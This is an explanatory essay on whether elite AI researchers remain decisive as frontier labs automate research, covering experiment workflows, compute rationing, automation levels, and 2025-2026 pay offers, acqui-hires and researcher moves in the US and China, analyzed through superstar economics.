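# Whether elite AI researchers stay decisive as AI research is automated

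## How frontier AI research is done and what automating it means

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the best known. They compete to hire specific elite researchers, a few hundred people at most. According to *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, the top earners make over ten times the million-dollar salaries of most of their colleagues.

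The same firms are building software to do the job. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. Both are agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. If firms sign record contracts with researchers while expecting software to do research within a year or two, either they doubt their own timetables or they think the researchers offer something that software will not supply soon enough, or at all. Whether the contracts are sensible depends on what researchers at these labs do all day and which parts of that work an agent could take over.

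### From an idea to a training run

A frontier model gets its abilities in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks such as writing code or solving science problems and is rewarded for good results. Researchers improve the next model by changing part of this process, such as the network's design, the data, the training algorithm or the reinforcement learning tasks.

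Suppose a researcher thinks a different design for one component would let a model learn more from the same data. She writes the change into the training code, trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares them. The comparison is often on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Testing on small models takes little computing power, but it is unreliable because a change can help a small model and do nothing for a large one. She therefore repeats the comparison at larger sizes to see whether the gain holds. Loss is useful for this kind of work because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

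If the gain survives, the lab still has to test whether the change works alongside the others it wants to make, since two changes that each help on their own may interfere with each other. Labs often call the experiments that prepare for a final training run "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI. The change goes into the main run, which produces the model the lab releases, only after these experiments. All of this needs supporting work. OpenAI lists writing evaluations, providing infrastructure for testing at scale, and catching bugs and misaligned behavior during training. A failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. Economists call such a step a bottleneck, meaning the input or step that limits total progress when the others become fast or cheap.

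Some researchers skip much of the sequence. In a "yolo run" (from "you only live once"), they put many ambitious changes into one training run and trust their intuition that the changes will work together. Epoch AI mentions skill at this as one thing that may set the best researchers apart. A successful yolo run replaces a long series of tests, but if the run fails, the researchers don't know which change caused the failure.

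### Why labs ration experiments

The final training runs that produce released models account for a small share of AI companies' spending on research and development computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that share for three companies. For OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6% of about $5 billion. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, it was 22.6% and 12.3%. The estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies, but the share was small at all three despite their very different sizes.

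Much of the rest is experiment compute, the computing power a lab spends on testing research ideas. Some also goes to generating synthetic training data and to models that the labs never release. Outsiders know little about the exact split. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

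Labs ration experiment compute because they have more ideas than chips to test them on. In August 2026, OpenAI placed new security restrictions on work with its Astra class of models. Within a week, the chips allocated to Astra in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, and the allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. This would be expected if worthwhile experiments were waiting for chips, but a lab might also fill idle chips with second-rate experiments, which weakens the evidence.

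Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the relation between people and chips with a simple equation that he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labor here includes the work of agents as well as people. Doubling labor alone multiplies progress by about 1.46, and ten times the labor yields only about 3.5 times the progress. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, a gain that would take about 3.5 times as much labor if the lab added only labor. The exponents are a modeling choice, and Tadepalli's conclusion does not depend on them. As agents add labor faster than the lab adds chips, each slot on the cluster becomes more valuable and wasting one sets the lab back more, which matters for the value of researchers.

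Epoch AI uses an imaginary lab to show what this could mean for hiring. The lab can run ten large experiments at once. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers barely helps, because they get the same two insights. The whole example depends on the assumption that their insights overlap this way. Researchers with different hunches might well learn different things, and Epoch AI acknowledges elsewhere in the essay that there is some diversity among researchers.

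### The six phases of research work

The superstar in that example has research taste, the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, which results to trust and when to stop. Breaking the job into parts helps show where taste enters it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into six phases and more than sixty tasks. It is named after O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations that economists use to study automation. O\*NET's own descriptions of computer research are too vague to be much use here. OpenAI has since sorted its own agents' work by the same six phases.

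| Phase | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Choosing whether to scale up a new method for the training that follows pretraining |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning a comparison that would show whether a new component helps |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the component into the training code |
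| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving users | Watching a training run and restoring it when something goes wrong |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployed systems, outside work | Working out whether a result supports the hypothesis |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo with the key takeaways |

Researchers use taste mainly in Decide, Design and Analyze tasks. They have to pick a problem, pick an experiment that could settle it, and judge whether a small improvement in loss is real or comes from a bug. Giving up on an approach is also a Decide task. Run tasks require some taste too, because an odd wobble in the loss two weeks into a large training run may be harmless or may ruin the model, and restarting is expensive.

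These judgments take up little of the working day. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work. They said that high-level planning took relatively little dedicated time but was crucial to a project's productivity, while writing prototype code and monitoring runs were often time-consuming. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analyzing results.

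A count of hours automated can mislead, because software could take over nine-tenths of a researcher's hours and still leave the researcher the tenth on which the results depend. Counts of agent output can also mislead. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August 2026, but a decision takes few words, so the share would probably be small even if agents were making many of the decisions.

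Epoch AI tries to get around this by rating each task separately, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks of the task and a person still makes the decisions. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. The list also describes how people do research, and future systems may work differently. Agents might not need the memo, for instance, if they can pass on what they learned in other ways.

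### Three levels of automation

A rating for each task doesn't show who chose it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff take on more open-ended work as they gain experience, and the same progression defines three levels for agents.

At the task level, agents carry out work that a person has specified. Anthropic's example is asking a new employee to fix a broken export button. OpenAI's research intern also belongs at this level, because OpenAI defines it as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that by November 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

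At the project level, people set a goal and agents work out how to reach it. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Anthropic describes setting the direction as their only meaningful role.

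At the goal level, agents also choose what is worth doing. In a human career, this is the stage when someone decides what a team should build next quarter. Agents that could work at this level and all those below it could design and train their own successors without people, which is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says it has not reached this point. OpenAI's 2028 target, as worded, also stops short of it, because the company describes a researcher that works under human supervision.

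Projects and goals are less distinct than this suggests. Any long project involves dozens of smaller choices about what to try next and which result to believe, and each requires a little taste. An agent that runs a month-long project well must already have some taste, so its success is evidence about whether AI can acquire taste, even while people still pick the projects.

### What "decisive" means

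Elite researchers are decisive if a lab without them would have clearly worse models after a year or two than a lab that employs them, even if both started with the same compute and AI systems. This assumes the lab without them fills those posts with the next-best people it can hire, who at a frontier lab are still very good.

The labs being compared need equal compute, because if one had both the best researchers and the most chips, its lead could come from either. They also need equally capable AI systems at the start, because a lead might otherwise come from a lab's agents rather than its staff. The systems can't stay equal if the elite researchers are good at their work, because their lab will soon have better agents. That gap is part of what the test is meant to measure.

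A new hire may know the results of expensive experiments that the hiring lab never ran, which Epoch AI lists among the possible reasons for high pay. This knowledge gives the lab a one-time head start, but it would not make the researcher decisive for long, because other labs can eventually run the experiments themselves, and by then the field may have moved on. If other labs continued to lag behind the researcher's lab, that would be much better evidence of the researcher's superior judgment.

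The lag is also hard to measure. Pretraining loss would capture some of it, but Kaplan points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a lab could fall behind in that later stage without the loss showing it.

In practice nobody can run this experiment, because real labs differ in people, chips and agents all at once. The usable evidence comes from rougher comparisons, such as what happens after a prominent researcher leaves, or how well a lab does with few chips. Epoch AI points to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with less compute than its American rivals, and treats its new algorithms as a sign of great research taste. This is suggestive, but the comparison is confounded because labs behind the frontier can learn from the leaders what works and skip some of the experiments, as Denain and Wu note.

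A researcher can also be worth an enormous salary without being decisive. A slight improvement to a model with hundreds of millions of users may earn back that salary even if the firm's position among its rivals never changes. High pay alone therefore does not show whether researchers are decisive, and there are three main ways to interpret it.

According to the rising-value view, automation makes the best human researchers more valuable, because each can direct more agents and a good choice of experiment has a larger effect.

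On the short-window view, the firms are paying for a brief period before AI replaces the skill they are buying.

On the rivalry view, the prices come from competition between very rich buyers and reveal little about how long human skill will matter.

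## What firms paid for AI researchers in 2025 and 2026

Most of the pay figures that these three views are meant to explain come from press reports about private offers, and the sources are usually unnamed or have a stake in the story. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides much more reliable figures, but they stop in 2021. The paper links researchers' publications to their US Census Bureau earnings records and follows 42,000 AI researchers over two decades.

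### Pay before the bidding war

The pay records come from state unemployment insurance systems, to which employers report what they pay. The study counts someone as an AI researcher if they have published more papers in AI or a closely related topic than in any other field. From 2001 to 2021, top 1% pay rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 at universities, in 2015 dollars. The sharp rise in industry began in the early 2010s, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests and technology companies built up their research teams.

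The $1.94 million is roughly the 99th percentile, so about one researcher in a hundred earned more. It doesn't show how much the few at the very top earned. Akcigit and colleagues think it somewhat understates top pay because it leaves out stock options that researchers have not yet exercised and any later gain on their shares.

Typical pay rose much less. Average pay for men doing AI research in industry rose from $120,000 a year in 2001–2010 to $158,000 in 2011–2021, and for women from $88,000 to $113,000. The gap between top industry pay and top university pay grew by 400% in AI over the two decades, compared with 75% for scientists overall. AI researchers who left a university for industry earned about 63% more than similar researchers who moved to another university, while the premium for scientists in general was 23%.

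Adjusted for inflation, $1.94 million in 2015 is about $2.6 million in 2025 dollars. Pay rose again after ChatGPT appeared. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a year-end review from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions packages of more than $700,000 for top-level software engineers around 2023. In the summer of 2025, Meta began offering far more than either amount.

### Meta's new lab and the $100 million offers

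Meta's models lagged behind its rivals' in early 2025. *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence* (Kopytoff, 2025) recounts how Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, first hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data-labeling startup Scale AI, as Meta's first chief AI officer. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI at the same time. Zuckerberg then recruited Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub, to lead a new superintelligence lab with Wang, and hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He announced the lab in a memo on June 30.

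The $100 million figure came from Sam Altman, chief executive of Meta's competitor OpenAI. He said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses and even higher yearly pay, and that none of his best people had accepted. Within days, several OpenAI researchers left for Meta. Kopytoff describes Altman's claim as being about $100 million compensation packages. That is a much weaker claim, because a package includes salary and stock as well as any bonus for joining, often over several years.

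Meta denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay, according to the Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning's *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (2026). Meta told staff that a few leadership posts would carry total pay of about $100 million, as the Chinese technology site 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026) reports. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta's offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value such researchers create.

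The two sides therefore agree that Meta put together packages of around $100 million for a few people. They disagree about whether any of these was a signing bonus, and no public contract settles this.

*Wired* reported in July 2025 that Meta had made larger offers to some OpenAI researchers, of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. Meta said reports were misrepresenting the size and structure of its packages. Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's AI models team, accepted a package from Meta worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. Apple did not try to match it, since the offer exceeded what Apple paid any of its leaders except the chief executive.

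Part of this money replaced stock that recruits gave up by leaving their old employers. The offers were also unusually liquid, because recruits would get cash or shares they could sell on the open market, whereas stock in a private company like OpenAI can be hard to sell. Many researchers therefore valued a dollar from Meta more than a dollar of private stock.

### Matt Deitke and Andrew Tulloch

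Two offers became the best-known examples of the bidding war.

Matt Deitke was 24, had left a doctoral program at the University of Washington and had co-founded a small startup called Vercept. The *New York Times* reported in July 2025 that Meta first offered him about $125 million in stock and cash over four years, and that he turned it down. After Zuckerberg met him in person, Meta raised the offer to $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million possible in the first year. Deitke accepted the new offer, which averages $62.5 million a year, more than twenty times the top 1% level of 2021 after adjusting for inflation.

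The offer to Andrew Tulloch was larger, but he refused it. Tulloch had spent 11 years at Meta, left for OpenAI in 2023 and then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that Meta had offered him a package worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, if he earned the highest possible bonuses and Meta's share price rose exceptionally. Meta rejected the newspaper's description.

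Tulloch joined Meta a few months later on terms that neither side has disclosed, according to *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, citing the *Journal*. The $1.5 billion that many later accounts describe as his contract was the maximum value of an offer he declined, and his actual pay could have been well below it.

### What rivals did to keep their staff

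In a memo to staff that *Wired* obtained, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, compared the departures to a burglary. He promised to adjust pay and find new ways to reward the company's best people.

OpenAI followed with special awards for about 1,000 people in research and engineering, to be paid quarterly over two years, The Verge reported in August 2025. The most sought-after researchers would get several million dollars each and engineers typically hundreds of thousands. DeepLearning.AI's review, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, gives a lower maximum of $1.5 million for OpenAI's retention bonuses. The *Journal* also put average stock compensation at about $1.5 million per OpenAI employee in 2025, so the review may have mixed up the two. By either account, the awards were far smaller than Meta's top offers but went to many more people.

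OpenAI also sped up the vesting of new employees' stock. Employees normally earn the right to keep their stock by staying for a set time, so faster vesting meant that a new employee who left early would lose less.

Other firms also recruited from rivals. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, hired more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google, including a vice president of engineering. Elon Musk's xAI hired more than a dozen from Meta. Musk called Meta's offers insane and told recruits that xAI's stock had more room to grow.

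### How an acqui-hire works

Firms spent some of the largest sums on acqui-hires, deals made mainly to obtain a company's people, instead of on pay packages. In the older form, a large firm bought a struggling startup, kept the engineers and shut down the product. Now the buyer takes the people it wants, and the startup continues to exist.

The newer kind of deal begins with the buyer paying for a license or a minority stake instead of the whole company. Google paid for nonexclusive licenses to a startup's technology, so the startup could go on using and selling it. Meta bought a minority stake. A full takeover would have brought products, customers and staff that the buyer might not want, and competition authorities could have taken months to review it. Authorities can still examine the newer deals, but these close much faster.

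The startup then passes most of the money to its shareholders by buying back their shares or paying a large dividend. For the investors, this works much like a sale. Meanwhile, the founders and selected staff resign and take jobs with the buyer. Their contracts usually include new stock that vests over several years, so a founder can be paid for both the old shares and the new job.

Everyone else stays with a company that has lost its leaders and often its best researchers. Their stock options may now be worth little or nothing. An option gives its holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it pays off only if the shares end up worth more than that price.

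| Deal | What the buyer paid for | Investors | Leaders | Staff who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | A nonexclusive license, reportedly $2.7 billion | Sold their shares at a price that put the company at about $2.5 billion | Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas returned to Google with about 30 others | About 100 people kept the chatbot business going |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | A 49% stake for $14.3 billion | Received a payout and kept a holding | Wang joined Meta and kept his seat on Scale's board | Shared in the payout if they had vested stock |
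| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | A nonexclusive license and the hires, reportedly $2.4 billion | About $1.2 billion | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and about 40 colleagues shared about $1.2 billion in pay packages | Joined another startup, Cognition, which bought the company |

Character.AI let people chat with invented characters. Its co-founder Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, before he left Google in 2021. The *Wall Street Journal*, which reported the $2.7 billion deal, said Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his shares and that people inside Google saw his return as the main reason for the deal. Character.AI later stopped training its own large models.

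Meta's payment for Scale AI is the hardest of the three to interpret as a price for people, because Meta also received a large share of a real business. Scale reportedly had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, and the payment valued the company at about $29 billion. Scale told employees that the proceeds would go to shareholders, including staff whose stock had vested. Wang was a major shareholder, so he received part of the $14.3 billion as an owner. A month after the deal, Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff. Some large customers, including Google, moved to cut back their work with Scale now that Meta partly owned it.

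OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, which made a coding tool, for about $3 billion. The deal fell through, and Google announced the same day that it was hiring Windsurf's leaders. Google's payment was split evenly between investors and pay packages, according to TechCrunch, which cited people with knowledge of the deal. For three days it was unclear what would happen to the roughly 250 remaining employees. Cognition, which makes a rival coding agent, then bought the rest of the company. It promised that every employee would share financially in the purchase and waived the minimum time they had to serve before their stock vested. Three weeks later Cognition laid off 30 of them and offered the others nine months' pay to leave.

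All three headline prices are much larger than what any one researcher received. The split between investors and hired staff is publicly known only for the Windsurf deal, in which the staff got about half.

### Pay at the end of 2026

No later offer in the United States has become as well known as those to Deitke and Tulloch. The best recent evidence on top pay is still Epoch AI's statement that the highest earners make more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues.

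Firms that do not train frontier models offer smaller sums. In November 2026, Serval, an American AI startup trying to fill 100 engineering jobs, was offering a $30,000 signing bonus and a $10,000 vacation, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026). Serval also paid $30,000 to any employee who referred a successful candidate.

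Pay in Israel falls somewhere in between. Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) reports monthly salaries of NIS 50,000 to NIS 90,000, plus stock options, for researchers in demand. The top salary comes to just over NIS 1 million a year, compared with the roughly NIS 974,000 in total yearly pay, including stock and bonuses, that data scientists at Meta in Israel reported. Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and a newer company called doubleAI compete there with the large technology firms.

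High pay has not kept researchers from leaving. In a count attributed to People in AI, Meta hired 778 research scientists over one year and lost 785. In the same count, Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, and its researchers had a median tenure of only 0.8 years. Fast growth shortens median tenure, so this figure is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's researchers tend to leave.

### China's market

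China now employs a larger share of leading AI researchers than the United States. The share working in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to a study by the think tank Carnegie China reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. More of the Chinese researchers are staying in China.

智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* gives the fullest account of what they earn, drawing on recruiters, company staff and researchers. The dollar amounts below use a rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

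| Group | Pay | In dollars | Size of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The very top | Over 100 million yuan a year | Over $14 million | A few people in each company's model team |
| Well-known senior researchers | Over 10 million yuan a year | Over $1.4 million | About 10 to 20 in each large company |
| The most sought-after new graduates | 5 million yuan a year or more | $700,000 or more | Dozens in each company |
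| Front-line researchers | 2 to 3 million yuan a year | $280,000 to $420,000 | The largest group |
| Doctoral interns in core areas | 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day | $700 to $830 a day | Not given |

Pay has risen fastest at the lower levels. A doctoral intern now earns in two days what one earned in a month two years earlier, about 10,000 yuan. A researcher at one large company said the minimum that ordinary researchers would accept had risen from 1 million yuan to 2 million in a year.

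Packages at this level include stock as well as cash. A doctoral candidate joining ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said his 6 million yuan included stock options, a bonus and "Doubao shares", a separate stock that ByteDance gives only to staff in its AI business. ByteDance has set a price for these shares and offers to buy them back. Some AI companies offer new graduates a signing bonus that shrinks the longer they wait to start. Those who start within a week get three months' pay, those who start within two weeks get two months', and those who wait more than three weeks get no bonus.

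Other reports put top pay much lower. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that yearly packages for elite specialists have reached 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million. Specialists with three to five years' experience at ByteDance, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi chatbot, routinely get 10 million yuan or more in cash and stock. Recruiters say that offers below 20 million yuan no longer tempt senior DeepSeek researchers. These figures may leave out the few people in each model team who earn over 100 million yuan. Both accounts rely on recruiters, who benefit when people believe that pay is high.

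Claims about new graduates' pay have even less support. One recruiter cited 8 to 9 million yuan for the best new doctoral graduates, and social media posts claimed that the retailer JD.com had offered 8 million. 宁明亮Seerning points out that none of the companies named has confirmed such an offer.

Pay jumped in late 2025, when a large technology company offered engineers at leading startups triple their salaries, and the startups raised pay to around 10 million yuan to keep them. At about the same time, ByteDance increased its spending on bonuses by 35% and on raises by 150%. Nearly 70 technical staff still left its model team, Seed, over a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026), the article behind ChinaTechNews's account, cites a recruiter who thinks ByteDance's losses look large partly because it has so many AI staff. Tech星球 counted more than 100 moves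 over the year by people in senior AI posts at China's large technology firms and leading model startups, and called the count incomplete. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI lost far fewer people.

### Who moved in 2026

Several of these researchers have since moved again. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the Character.AI deal brought him back. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic the same week (Southern 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had joined Anthropic in May.

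Thinking Machines Lab lost four of its co-founders within a year. Tulloch left first, for Meta. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Lilian Weng resigned in July, saying she was exhausted, and two days later news came out that she was joining OpenAI to lead its research on recursive self-improvement, according to the Chinese site 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

Zoph and Metz did not stay at OpenAI for long. Metz joined Meta in late August and reports to Wang, which Fried confirmed with a person familiar with the move (*Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026). Days later, Google announced that it had hired Zoph as a vice president of research. A Google spokesman said Zoph would bring his expertise in reinforcement learning to the team behind Gemini, Google's main model (IT之家, *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发*, 2026). Zoph had begun his career at Google in 2016,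 and in four years he moved from Google to OpenAI, to Thinking Machines, back to OpenAI and back to Google. None of these reports gives the terms of either man's new contract.

Meta was losing people too. Jiahui Yu, one of the 11 recruits Zuckerberg named when he announced the lab, said on August 14 that he was leaving to found a company. He had led work on models that handle images and video as well as text. 智东西 thinks he was very likely among those who got $100 million, but it is guessing and cites no source for his pay. Pang, the recruit from Apple, had also left by then.

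Tulloch's departure became public on September 9, less than a year after he returned to Meta. He had delayed it until Meta launched a new family of models and an assistant, both called Muse, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). The terms he finally accepted are unknown, including what he gave up by leaving. A six-year package like the one he turned down in 2025 would have had most of its term left.

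The most senior departure was that of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who left in August after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate machine learning, science and engineering. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reports his departure and a reorganization of Google's AI leadership. Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, all longtime Google researchers or engineers, went with him. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had tried to persuade them to stay, according to 量子位's *突发，Jeff Dean离职创业！谷歌股价应声蒸发1.34万亿* (2026), which cites *Wired*. Vinyals told *Wired* that making any fundamental change at a large company means overcoming a lot of inertia.

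### Startups founded by well-known researchers

Dean's new company had no office and no staff beyond its founders when he announced it. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures co-led the first funding round, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, took part and will supply cloud computing, according to 华尔街见闻's *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini 4*. The founders had not disclosed how much they raised or what the company was worth.

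Other startups of this kind have disclosed their valuations, or the press has reported them. Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion in April 2025 at a reported valuation of $32 billion, before it had released a product. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion that July at a valuation of $12 billion, when it was less than a year old. Humans&, whose founders came from Anthropic, xAI and Google, raised $480 million in January 2026 at a valuation of about $4.5 billion. Two months later AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, raised about $1 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, not counting the new money.

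The valuation of a new AI lab is different from what its founders are paid. If investors buy a tenth of a lab for $1 billion, they value the whole lab at $10 billion, but the founders cannot spend their shares until someone buys them. Much of the cash a new lab raises goes to computing power. Valuations still matter for pay at the large firms, because a researcher weighing an offer from Meta or Google may also be able to start a company worth billions on paper.

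In China, the founders have mostly avoided building general models, which only about a dozen companies there can still afford to train at scale. Qi Junyuan, who ran the desktop version of ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, founded an agent company and raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to ChinaTechNews. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, left to start an agent company in Shanghai. Startups used to offer lower salaries and make up the difference with stock options. Many of the new ones, which have about a dozen core engineers, match or exceed the large firms' cash pay and also offer equity.

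## The view that automation makes the best researchers more valuable

Firms kept paying for famous researchers in 2026 while the firms' own AI agents took over more of the research. On the rising-value view, this makes sense because agents make the work around a researcher's judgment cheap and fast, so the quality of that judgment matters more. Anson Ho argued this in May 2026 in Epoch AI's essay on superstar pay, which builds on economist Sherwin Rosen's 1981 paper *The Economics of Superstars*.

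### Rosen's superstar effect

Rosen noticed that the best performers earn far more than those just below them, although most of the audience can barely tell the difference. *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement 2002) summarizes his explanation, which requires two conditions. One person's work must reach a large market, as a singer's voice could once there were phonographs. Quantity must also be a poor substitute for quality. In Rosen's example, a series of mediocre singers does not add up to one outstanding performance. When both conditions hold, small differences in ability become large differences in pay, which economists call the superstar effect.

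In a hypothetical case, a product earns $10 billion a year. Many researchers could raise those earnings by 1%, and one could raise them by 1.1%. Hiring a second ordinary researcher adds nothing, because he would find the same 1%. Ordinary researchers are plentiful and compete for jobs, so a firm can hire one for, say, $1 million. The better researcher adds $10 million a year more than any of them. If two firms with such a product want her, they will bid her pay up to about $11 million, which is eleven times an ordinary researcher's pay for a 10% larger improvement.

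Most of the gap disappears if either condition fails. If the product earned only $10 million a year, the better researcher would add $10,000 more than the others. And if a second ordinary researcher could supply the missing 0.1%, no firm would pay the better researcher a premium of more than $1 million, because it could hire the second researcher for that amount.

An Epoch AI essay compares occupations by how far one person's work can reach. An American actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor. For truck drivers, who can drive only one truck at a time, the ratio is 1.4. This fits Rosen's theory, although actors may also differ more in talent or luck than drivers do. AI researchers reach an unusually large market. ChatGPT had almost a billion users when the essay appeared, and the same few models served all of them, so one improvement could reach everyone at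 once.

Chief executives allow a better test, since listed companies publish both their pay and the value of the firm. In 2008 Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, modeled a market in which firms of different sizes compete for executives of different talent. The same talent adds more money at a larger firm, so the largest firm outbids the others for the best executive. Pay then follows this rule:

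w′(n) = C × S(n)^γ × T′(n)

Here n is an executive's rank, and w′(n) and T′(n) are the differences in pay and in talent between one rank and the next. S(n) is the size of the firm, and C measures how strongly talent affects earnings. The exponent γ is 1 if a good executive improves a large firm by the same percentage as a small one, and less than 1 if large firms are harder to change. Their data fit a γ of 1, so a firm twice the size pays twice as much for the same difference in talent.

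Gabaix and Landier calculated that replacing the 250th-best executive with the best one would raise a firm's value by only 0.016%, yet the best one earns over 500% more. They got the 0.016% by fitting their model to pay and firm sizes, not by measuring what executives achieved, so it shows that tiny differences in talent could explain the pay gap, not that they do. The link between pay and firm size has held up in later data. *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, reports that average firm value fell by 17% from 2007 to 2009 and executives' pay by 28%. Over the next two years, firm value rose by 19% and pay by 22%.

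### Why more researchers may not replace a better one

The harder condition to establish for AI research is that quantity can't replace quality. Epoch AI argues for it by imagining a lab that can run only ten large experiments. A superstar would get three insights from them, while very good researchers would get two, however many of them the lab hired. At that rate, the lab would need fifteen experiments to get three insights without the superstar. If a large experiment costs $20 million, she saves the lab $100 million.

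The result changes quickly if the insights overlap less. Two very good researchers who share only one insight have three between them, as many as the superstar. If each researcher's two insights were drawn at random from the ten, two researchers would have 3.6 different insights on average, and three would have 4.9. Very good researchers might well think alike, since they read the same papers and come from the same few labs, but Epoch AI does not measure how much their insights overlap.

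Automation's effect on the value of the best researchers depends on whether they find the same ideas as others sooner or find ideas that others would miss. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), written at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, compares people with agents. It represents undiscovered ideas as apples on a tree, and a searcher's height determines which ones they can reach. Each further hour of searching finds a fixed fraction of the reachable apples that remain, so each additional searcher of the same height finds fewer.

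A lab can make up for a researcher who is merely faster by hiring more people, but no number of less capable colleagues can replace one who solves problems they can't. Epoch AI acknowledges that even such a researcher is worth much less if the lab already has several people with the same ability.

### A better choice is worth more on a larger budget

For a researcher, the equivalent of firm size is the amount of compute she directs. Suppose her skill at choosing experiments is equivalent to having 5% more compute, so the lab learns as much from $1 billion of compute as it otherwise would from $1.05 billion. Her skill is then worth $50 million. If she directed $10 billion of compute, the same skill would be worth $500 million.

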